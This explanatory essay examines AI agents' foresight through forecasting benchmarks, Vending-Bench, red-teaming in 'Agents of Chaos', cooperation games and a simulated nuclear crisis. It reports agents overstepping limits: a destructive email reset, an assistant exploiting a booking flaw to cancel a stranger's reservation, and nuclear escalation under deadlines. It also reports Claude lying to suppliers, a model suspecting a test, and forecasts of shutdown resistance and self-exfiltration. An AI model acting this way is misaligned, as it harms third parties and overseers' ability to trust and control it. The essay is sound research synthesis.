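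ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasters, uses software to generate some questions from public data such as share prices and takes the rest from platforms where people bet on or predict one-off events. It converts Brier scores into an index. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a perfect forecaster would get 100%, an uninformed guesser 50%, and a forecaster who was as wrong as possible 0%. The published scores fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score).

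The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. The superforecasters' median forecast still ranked first overall that month with an index of 69.3, according to Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range*. Lightning Rod is an AI company, and its own model came fourth with 67.7. These indexes correspond to Brier scores of about 0.094 and 0.104 by the formula above.

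The best AI system, made by the company Cassi AI, did worse than the superforecasters, but a system exactly as accurate as they are would fall at least that far behind by chance about 41% of the time. The test therefore found no reliable difference between them, though this doesn't show that they are equally accurate. The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for questions they never saw.

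Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, objected in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) that AI was still well behind superforecasters on questions from prediction platforms. The superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.039 and the best AI about 0.059, but by July Cassi's system had overtaken them on these questions. A later and stronger criticism is that ForecastBench gives entrants the current market price with each of these questions, so they could do fairly well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, a forum post from August, Dominus (2026) found that 442 entrants had done worse than the price and that none had reliably beaten it. At the usual 5% threshold, about 26 of the 527 entrants would have appeared to beat it by luck even if none was really better. A good score on these questions therefore partly reflects what human bettors already know. This also applies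 to the superforecasters, who didn't reliably beat the price either.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. Professional forecasters and AI systems ("bots") answer the same new questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. One question in spring 2026 was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus combines the forecasts of ten professionals into one team forecast and those of the ten best bots into another. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

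| Season | Bot team's average score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last two gaps are small enough to be due to chance. However, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that summer. In spring, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins.

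In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. The cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and bots. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, so comparing AIs with the Metaculus professionals is more informative.

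These results show that AI systems can predict events to some extent, but not how well they predict over years, because most of the questions resolve within months. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks people still have an advantage over longer periods, though AI forecasters haven't existed long enough for a rigorous test. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI firm, says that AI agents, like people, are sometimes too confident and sometimes misapply probability. The agents' great advantage is that they can do a week's research in half an hour.

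A more serious limitation for this purpose is that the questions seldom concern the forecaster's own actions. A bot that predicts Tesla's deliveries cannot change them. An agent about to delete a folder needs to compare what will happen if it deletes the folder with what will happen if it doesn't. Only one of those outcomes will ever occur, and there is no large set of resolved questions about that folder to learn from.

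### From a forecast to a decision

An agent with a good forecast may still fail to act on it. Fifty-six AI agents bet on World Cup football matches over 39 days in 2026, while software recorded their reasoning and stated probabilities. Stair AI (2026), the company that ran the contest, calculated that with the same forecasts and starting money, 68% of the agents would have finished with more money if they had sized their bets to match their own probabilities.

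The company also reports that in 24% of bets, agents acted against the outcome their own reasoning most supported. Some of those bets may have been sensible. Suppose an agent gives Brazil a 55% chance of winning and its opponent 20%. A contract that pays £1 if the chosen team wins costs 60p for Brazil and 10p for the opponent. On average, betting on Brazil loses 5p and betting on the opponent gains 10p, so the agent should back the less likely winner. The calculation about bet sizes is better evidence of a gap between forecasts and actions, but it covers only one tournament. Stair AI also sells tools for auditing agents, so it benefits from finding such gaps.

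### Working towards a goal for a year

METR's task horizon is the best-known measure of sustained action. METR gives AI agents tasks, measures each task's length by how long it takes skilled people, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) lists at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

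A 50% success rate is low for work that could do damage. If the risk of failure were the same in every hour of work, a model that completed half of all 16-hour tasks would reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about 14 minutes or less.

A long task horizon also doesn't show how far ahead an agent looks, because the time a task takes doesn't determine how long its consequences last. A command that erases a company's records may take ten seconds to type and have consequences for years, while a 16-hour programming exercise in an isolated test environment may have none once it ends. The measure also counts finished tasks, so an agent would get full credit for finishing one even if it needlessly damaged something that the scoring ignored.

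Running a business comes closer to testing foresight, because early decisions affect later income. In 2025, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, released Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model managed a vending machine. In its replacement, *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to make as much money as it can. It must find suppliers, negotiate by e-mail, restock the machine and pay a daily fee of $2. A model that did nothing would run out of money after 250 days.

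More can go wrong in the new version than in the original. Suppliers may overcharge, substitute worse terms or go out of business, deliveries may be late, and customers may demand refunds. The model also gets better tools for taking notes and setting reminders. A full run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, so the model must keep track of decisions it made thousands of steps earlier.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these scores from September:

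| Model | Average final balance | Multiple of the starting $500 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 31 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 29 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 22 times |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 21 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 18 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 | 11 times |
| Grok 4.3 | $35 | 0.07 times |

The best models keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and get good prices by negotiating persistently or finding better suppliers. Even so, the benchmark's makers estimated that a good strategy could earn roughly $63,000, about four times what Astra made.

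Weaker runs often fail because the model relies on the wrong people. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid a supplier before agreeing what it was buying, then found that the supplier had gone out of business. It also bought cans of soda for $2.40 and energy drinks for $6, which left little room for profit. In a real trial at the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2025, one Claude agent ran a vending kiosk and another acted as its chief executive. The business started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and was soon in financial ruin.

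A model can also predict much about its situation and still plan badly because it is too suspicious. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, describes Claude Fable 5.2's attempt at Vending-Bench 2. The model recognised the test and recalled details of the research paper behind it. It took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap and customers' complaints for exam questions. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the rules do include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands. But it placed only small orders, missed out on wholesale prices and finished 12th.

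### Whether long tasks fail at random

If agents fail in long tasks because they consistently pursue a wrong goal, developers need to find that goal. If they fail at random, the failures are more like industrial accidents. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to separate the two by running each model at least 30 times on the same question. They divided its error into two parts:

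error = bias² + variance

An agent's error consists of bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. Suppose an agent should order 100 cans. If it orders 150 in every run, its squared error is 2,500, all from bias. If it orders 50 in half its runs and 150 in the other half, its average order is correct and its average squared error is still 2,500, but all from variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence", which would be 0 in the first case and 1 in the second.

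They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, adapting this sum to each. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could have explained the result, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate but still more incoherent.

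Making the models bigger did not reliably make their errors more consistent. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were just as inconsistent or more so, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical curve. As those models grew, bias shrank faster than variance, meaning they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

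Averaging a model's answers to a question divides the variance from random error by about the number of answers. Hägele and colleagues point out that this seldom works for actions in the world. A model can average ten answers to a chemistry question, but it can't average the results of an irreversible action such as deleting a database. Random error also makes an agent's own future behavior harder to predict. An agent may switch off a safeguard expecting to switch it back on later, and then fail to do so.

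The study is weaker evidence about harmful goals. Its tasks mostly had clear right answers and well-specified aims, and Hägele and colleagues expect consistent error to dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. An agent can also have a goal and still produce varied results, like a burglar who tries a different window each night. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and the steady year-long runs of the best models on Vending-Bench 2 suggest that newer systems stay on task for longer. Error-incoherence is a share of a model's error rather than a failure rate, so it can rise even while the model makes fewer mistakes.

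### Damage that an agent had reason to expect

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes how twenty AI researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make AI agents misbehave. The agents had their own e-mail accounts, lasting memory and almost unrestricted control of a virtual computer. One researcher asked a colleague's agent to keep a made-up password secret. The agent agreed, but later revealed that a secret existed. The researcher then told it to delete the e-mail containing the password, but it had no tool for deleting e-mails.

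When she kept pressing, the agent found that it could reset its whole email setup, which it called a "nuclear" solution. It asked her to confirm, and when she did, it went ahead and lost access to its mail. It never properly checked whether the secret was gone.

The agent recognised that the reset was drastic, since it called it "nuclear". But it didn't fully predict the consequences, because it never established whether the reset would remove the secret. Its judgement of what mattered was worse, since it put a stranger's fictional password ahead of an e-mail account that its owner had given it to use. It asked for permission before taking an irreversible step, as a cautious agent should, but it asked the person who wanted the damage and never consulted its owner. A rule that agents must seek approval would not have helped here unless it also specified whose approval they need.

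The agent ran on Kimi K2.5, a freely downloadable model, and the researchers had ignored some of the security advice for the software that connected it to its tools. Shapira and colleagues looked for examples of failure and did not estimate how often agents fail. Some of their agents' other mistakes were failures to look ahead. One agent, told to check its e-mail and respond when appropriate, kept replying to messages it had already answered because nobody had told it when to stop.

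In a case from August 2026, no one was trying to make the AI fail. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy*, an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a fitness class that was sold out. The assistant found a security flaw and booked him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he asked it to move him up a waiting list, the assistant discovered that the booking system let one user cancel another's reservation, and used this to remove a stranger from the list.

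The assistant moved its user up the waiting list by cancelling the stranger's place, so predicting the stranger's loss took no special skill. Axios doesn't report the assistant's reasoning, and the assistant may not have considered the stranger at all. But a person with the same access would normally understand that having a place on a waiting list doesn't give them the right to cancel someone else's.

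Agents may also misjudge whether their actions have real consequences. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had given police in Philadelphia a false tip about an unsolved murder and submitted incomplete visa applications on a US government website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which quotes The Verge. Anthropic is now cutting its internal tests off from the live internet. A model that mistakes a real form for part of a test has no reason to expect damage from submitting it, even if it knows exactly what a real submission would do. Fable 5.2 correctly suspected that it was in a simulation, but the same suspicion could be dangerous in a real business.

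The vending-machine tests show more clearly what models knew, because they record the models' reasoning. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79, then told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged those lower prices. In another run, a supplier matched a price that Opus had invented. Opus knew the truth and used the lie in a way likely to work, so an inability to predict consequences does not explain its behavior.

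On this evidence, AI systems are weaker at weighing consequences than at the other two parts of foresight, at least when the damage falls on someone else. Forecasting has improved until the best systems are hard to distinguish from experts, and sustained action is improving quickly but remains unreliable. There is no similar sign of steady progress in how much weight agents give to other people's losses. This conclusion is tentative because it rests on a few striking cases and one simulated business, in which the model operates under instructions that only its bank balance counts. Some of the weakness may therefore come from the instructions, and an owner who wanted an agent to consider suppliers' losses could start by including that in them.

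## Whether looking ahead makes AI agents more restrained

When a model in Vending-Bench 2 lied to a supplier, the lie mostly hurt the supplier, so looking further ahead gave the model little selfish reason to be honest. Other experiments use games in which greed eventually hurts the greedy agent too, so if foresight can restrain a selfish AI agent at all, it should do so in these games.

### A lake that five agents share

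*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of one language model fish the same lake. The lake starts with 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose how much to catch, then learn what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish double by the end of the month, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the fish never recover. A game lasts at most 12 months.

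If each agent catches 10 tons in the first month, 50 tons remain and double to 100, so the group can catch the same amount every month. At 12 tons each, the lake is empty within three months:

| Month | Fish at the start | Total catch | Fish left | Fish after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 80 |
| 2 | 80 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |

Each agent ends up with 32 tons, compared with the 120 it would get by taking 10 tons a month for a year. If the other four take 10 tons each, the fifth can grab the remaining 60 at once, but that is only half of what it would get by holding back all year. A selfish agent that looked a year ahead would therefore protect the lake, though it might still try to take slightly more than its share.

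Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, all of them now old. Each model played five games with the lake, five with a shared pasture and five with a river that factories pollute, all with the same arithmetic. GPT-4o made the resource last the full year in 53% of its games, Claude 3 Opus in 47%, GPT-4 Turbo in 40%, Qwen-110B in 20% and GPT-4 in 7%. The other models in the main comparison never did. Several used up the whole resource in the first month, so each agent got 20 units when it could have had 120.

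The researchers think most models failed because they could not work out the long-term effects of overuse. Models that more often chose a sustainable catch in separate test problems also lasted much longer in the game. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since stronger models tend to do better at everything. Even the best models chose sustainably at most 30% of the time when they decided alone, so they relied heavily on talking to each other. When the researchers removed the discussions, overuse rose by 22%.

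In another test, the researchers used a question from moral philosophy, "What if everybody did that?" They added a line to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The resource then lasted four months longer on average. However, the stated amount was the exact sustainable limit, so the line may have helped because the agents no longer had to calculate it. *Theory of Scene* (2026) leaves the line out of its version of GovSim because the line supplies reasoning that the agents should produce themselves.

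Either way, agents with an accurate prediction used it to hold back. This supports the view that foresight makes agents more restrained, at least where an agent's overuse harms the agent itself.

Goals still mattered. In one variation, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before being joined by a fifth, which was told to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of games that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average gain fell by nearly half. The newcomer ran on the same model as the others, so it could presumably predict about as well, although it had not seen the earlier months. In one game it overfished at first, then cut back after the others argued with it.

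Later studies mostly change the rules, so their results are hard to compare with the 2024 survival rates. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Nguyen and colleagues in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences sustained a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), the five agents can write their own rules, fine each other, move resources between members or expel someone. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the chance of all five surviving by 22.5 percentage points. When the catch could not feed everyone, that advantage disappeared, though longer reasoning partly made up for the loss.

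Sornette and colleagues would expect cooperation to weaken under scarcity. But a drop in survival is not evidence of coercion, because even five perfectly considerate agents cannot all survive on a lake that supports fewer than five. There is little evidence about how the strongest current models would manage the original lake. As late as August 2026, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran GovSim with GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3 and other models from 2025 or earlier.

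### Why reasoning made some models less generous

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation, although the lake results suggest that models that reason better also cooperate better. Two studies from 2025 found that models that reasoned better cooperated less.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a game in which four players each have 100 points and either keep them or put them in a common pot. The pot is doubled and split equally among the players. A player who contributes 100 points therefore gets 50 back, and each of the other three gains 50. If everyone contributes, each player finishes with 200 points. If nobody does, each finishes with 100. If only one player keeps their points, that player finishes with 250.

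GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 single games when it answered directly. When the researchers made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed only 33% of the time, and most of the fall came with the first five or six steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect. Li and Shirado then compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering:

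| Ordinary model and reasoning counterpart | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

In a single game, keeping the points always earns a player more, and a model that calculates the payoffs will find this. The instructions didn't tell the models to maximise their own points, but GPT-4o added that aim in one trial, where the last of its five reasoning steps was to ensure its self-interest. Its reasoning recognised that the other players would lose but gave their losses little weight.

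Li and Shirado raise the possibility that training to please human users makes models generous by default, while reasoning methods come partly from programs built to win at poker, where one player's gain is another's loss. Their suggestion does not explain why Claude stayed generous when it reasoned.

A single game is also a poor test of foresight because it has no later rounds to look ahead to. In the more informative ten-round version, all-GPT-4o groups averaged 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups averaged 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less and less, which lowered earnings for the whole group.

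A selfish but patient player had reason to contribute. If the others contribute until someone cheats and then stop for good, the repeated-game condition implies that any player with a discount factor above (250 − 200) ÷ (250 − 100), or one third, does better by contributing. The o1 model's behaviour therefore looks more like a failure to consider later rounds than too much foresight. But the researchers had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so o1 could not know how many more rounds to expect.

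The second study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), let agents enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, an agent received 20 tokens, chose how many to contribute to a pot that grew by 60%, and received an equal share of it. It also chose between a group whose members could reward or fine each other and one whose members could not. Each token spent on a fine took three from the target. Each agent earned 52 tokens a round if all cooperated fully in the group with fines, and 40 if no one contributed.

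| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Decisions to contribute 5 tokens or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 12.6 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% |

In the earlier experiment that inspired this one, people averaged 18.3 tokens. They relied more on fines than on rewards, whereas every model preferred rewards. The o1-mini agents avoided the group with fines in 72% of their choices and often explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. Agents that looked further ahead would have had reason to choose the group with fines, where cooperation could pay everyone more.

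The average contribution of o3-mini rose with its reasoning effort, which complicates the title's claim that reasoning corrupts. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran high-effort o3-mini and o1-preview only once each, compared with five times for each of the other models, so neither result is secure.

Both studies measured unwillingness to help, which is different from aggression. Li and Shirado also gave models the chance to punish a player who had taken points from someone else. o1 punished that player 59% of the time and GPT-4o 98%, so o1 was less inclined to hurt others even when it had a good reason.

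### Whether later models differ

The link between reasoning and selfishness is weaker in newer models, partly because many of them are selfish in these games even without reasoning. *CoopEval* (2026) tested models on four games in which selfish choices benefit the individual but leave the group worse off. Without a mechanism to support cooperation, modern models nearly always made the selfish choice, whether or not they were reasoning models.

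Reasoning can also lead to cooperation. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told each of nine models how similar its partner was before a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six of them never cooperated at 0% similarity and always did at 100%, and their choices fit the study's mathematical model more closely when they reasoned more. An agent that expects an identical partner to make the same choice has a good reason to cooperate, because both earn more if they cooperate than if they cheat. This would help copies work together, but not necessarily for anyone else's benefit, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

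Some models adjust their behavior to how many rounds of a game are left. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated through round nine and cheated in round ten, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 71.5% of the time, sometimes even after its partner had cheated, while GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5% of the time. The models differed far less in strategic skill than in cooperation, which depended heavily on which company had made them.

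*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 responded more strongly to a partner's strategy than non-reasoning models did. Unlike the non-reasoning models, they also cooperated every time in a game where cooperation was plainly best for everyone.

By contrast, several open-source models in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) cooperated at high rates whether they kept the same partner or changed partners, while people adjusted their behaviour. Those models seem to cooperate by habit, since a selfish player has much less reason to cooperate with a partner it won't meet again. A longer memory can also reduce cooperation. In one game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it could see one past round but 25% of the time when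 it could see 80, while Gemma-3-12B always cooperated.

Gemini 3 Pro's behaviour fits the view that foresight restrains a selfish agent as long as someone can respond to what it does. The results from 2025 support neither view strongly. They show that calculation can remove a model's default generosity, but o1 did not look far enough ahead to cooperate out of self-interest instead.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

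In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested models in a conflict where one side's gain was the other's loss. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

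On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and chose an action. The action did not have to match the announcement. Both sides acted at the same time. They had 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, with sanctions and conventional war in between. Payne ranked these on a scale from −95 to 1,000 that the models could not see. A limited nuclear strike on a military target was at 450, and a threat to destroy major cities was at 850.

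At least one side reached 450 in 95% of the games and 850 in 76%. The models differed in how far they went:

| Model | Games in which it reached 450 | Games in which it reached 850 | Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne describes every action from 450 up as tactical nuclear use. This may slightly overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because an action at 850 is a threat.

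No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action they took was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which they did 45 times (6.9% of choices). Payne's conclusion that no model ever chose accommodation or withdrawal is a little too strong, since pulling forces back is a kind of withdrawal, but no model offered to give up anything it had held before the crisis.

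Nuclear attacks rarely made the other side back down. Payne reports in his main text that opponents de-escalated after 18% of actions at 450 or above, but the figure in his appendix is 14%.

The scoring gave a player who understood it and wanted to win good reason to escalate. The side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game outright. Threats against cities had their full effect on territory only after one side had crossed the threshold of 450. Fighting wore down both armies, but civilian deaths did not count towards victory or defeat.

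Better prediction did not make the models more restrained. Claude predicted its opponents' moves most accurately, with an average error of 85 points on the scale, against 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini. It also reached 450 in more games than either. When the stakes were low, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust, but once it chose nuclear options, it usually went further than it had announced.

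Claude sometimes recognised a risk and took it anyway. In a game against itself, it wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and threatened its opponent's cities on the same turn. These results support the view that agents can use foresight to do harm, although a comparison of three models cannot show that better forecasting caused the aggression.

### What the deadlines changed

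GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline against other models, and then won six of eight with one. Claude's results went the other way:

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |

GPT-5.2 won more because it escalated more. With a deadline, the median of its highest action per game rose from 175 (moving nuclear weapons forward) to 900. It reached 450 in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the 15th and last turn. It reasoned that "there is no future turn to recover", launched a limited nuclear strike and won.

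A deadline removes the threat of later retaliation, just as the last round did for Gemini 3 Pro. On this reading, GPT-5.2 was restrained as long as it expected to face the consequences, which supports the view that foresight makes AI agents more restrained.

But GPT-5.2 also had to look ahead to see that it would certainly lose. It then had a reason to attack while it still could, like the declining state in Fearon's theory. It may have looked equally far ahead in both kinds of game but seen a different future. The deadlines therefore show how a model reacts when the game is about to end, but don't show whether a model that could see further would be more peaceful.

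Fear of retaliation does not fully explain GPT-5.2's earlier restraint either. It often recognised that its opponents were exploiting its caution, but it stayed cautious even as it lost territory. Payne suspects that post-training gave it a general reluctance to escalate, which only a desperate situation could overcome, but he cannot check this from outside OpenAI. Even under a deadline, GPT-5.2 never chose all-out nuclear war, and it described its strikes as limited to military targets.

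The reversal matters for safety testing whatever its cause, because many real tasks also have a last step. Someone who had watched GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have judged it harmless. Payne recommends testing models both with and without time pressure.

Payne's evidence for the effect of deadlines has a serious weakness, which he acknowledges. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the model was warned that failure to strike first meant "certain destruction". In another, it was told that its opponent planned to overthrow its government and that "all options must be considered". Such instructions could produce nuclear attacks without any deadline. The contest over minerals is better evidence because its description did not mention nuclear weapons, but GPT-5.2 played it only twice.

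Chance is another possible explanation. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models. If deadlines had no effect, those wins would still split this unevenly between games with and without deadlines, in either direction, about 6% of the time. This calculation treats the games as independent, although GPT-5.2 played the same two opponents throughout.

Random accidents also add noise to the results. When a model chose a nuclear option, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with something more extreme. Only the model that suffered the accident knew about it, and no model told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. At least one accident happened in 86% of the games. Both of GPT-5.2's all-out nuclear wars began with such an accident, after it had chosen actions at 725 and 950. Gemini chose its only all-out war deliberately, on the fourth turn of the scenario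 that urged it to strike first.

Payne also didn't test people in the same crises. He cites a 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated conflict between the United States and China. That study, however, used older models and different rules. People might also escalate in a game that rewards it, since they know nobody will die. To separate the models' tendencies from the effects of the rules, researchers would need to run the same crisis with and without a deadline, give players something to gain from peace, and have people play it too.

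## Speed and scale compared with values

In the one-round contribution game, one reasoning model nearly always contributed and another never did, which is a difference in values. Speed and scale determine how often a model's values can lead to harm. Because the harm formula multiplies these factors, nobody can say how much of the harm comes from each, just as nobody can say how much of a field's area comes from its length. It is more useful to ask which factor varies most and which ones people can change.

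In the opening example, 1,000 copies of an AI agent take 8 million actions in the time a person takes 160. To keep expected harm at the person's level through better behaviour alone, developers would have to cut the share of harmful actions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50 million.

They could also spread the reduction across several factors. Suppose better training cuts the harmful share a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, and automatic monitoring stops a harmful process in about five minutes instead of eight hours, another hundredfold reduction. If tighter permissions also cut the damage per harmful action to a fifth, the total reduction would be 100 × 100 × 5 = 50,000-fold.

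Running fewer or slower copies also reduces harm, but it reduces useful work too. An operator who runs 10 copies instead of 1,000 cuts both expected harm and output by 99%. Lowering the share of actions that cause harm doesn't reduce output unless the training also makes the agent worse at its job. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to prefer safer agents to slower ones, but they also need to know how safe their agents are.

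### Why rare failures become likely

If each action has the same small chance *p* of causing a failure, and failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* actions is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For a failure that happens once in a million actions on average, this gives:

| Actions | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

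The 1,000 copies take a million actions an hour, so they would more likely than not have such a failure in their first hour. A person taking 20 actions an hour would need about 17 years of eight-hour days, without a day off, to take a million.

Failures this rare are hard to rule out with ordinary testing. To be 95% confident that the share of harmful actions is below 1 in 50 million, a developer would need about 150 million test actions with no failures. The copies are fast enough to take that many actions in 150 hours, but someone or something would have to judge every action correctly, and the test situations would have to resemble real use.

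In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the example of a chat model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in a hundred million. A test of a million prompts would probably include none of these, while ten billion user prompts would include about a hundred.

### Forecasting failures from small tests

Developers could instead try to predict failures that their tests are too small to reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) do this by measuring each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces a dangerous answer. A model's answers vary, so the same query might produce 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer. The elicitation probability can therefore be informative even if the model refused every query in the original test.

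The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query in a small test.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and keep the ten highest scores.
3. Plot these scores against the logarithm of how rare they are, fit a straight line and extend it to a larger number of queries.

A straight line on this plot means that −ln *p* for the most dangerous query shrinks by the same proportion whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented figures, that the worst of 100 queries succeeds once in 10,000 attempts and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 1,000. The value of −ln *p* has then fallen by a quarter, and the line predicts another fall of a quarter at each later step:

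| Number of queries | −ln *p* for the worst query | Chance of a dangerous answer to that query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.18 (forecast) | about 1 in 180 |
| 100,000 | 3.89 (forecast) | about 1 in 49 |

Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how likely the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 was to elicit such instructions. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

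The researchers also forecast whether unusual instructions from a developer would lead Claude 3.5 Sonnet to seek power, resist shutdown or move its own data elsewhere. Their forecasts were off by an average of 5 percentage points, but the model was answering multiple-choice questions rather than taking real actions. In most of the chemical and biological tests, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to calculate than the probability of any useful answer.

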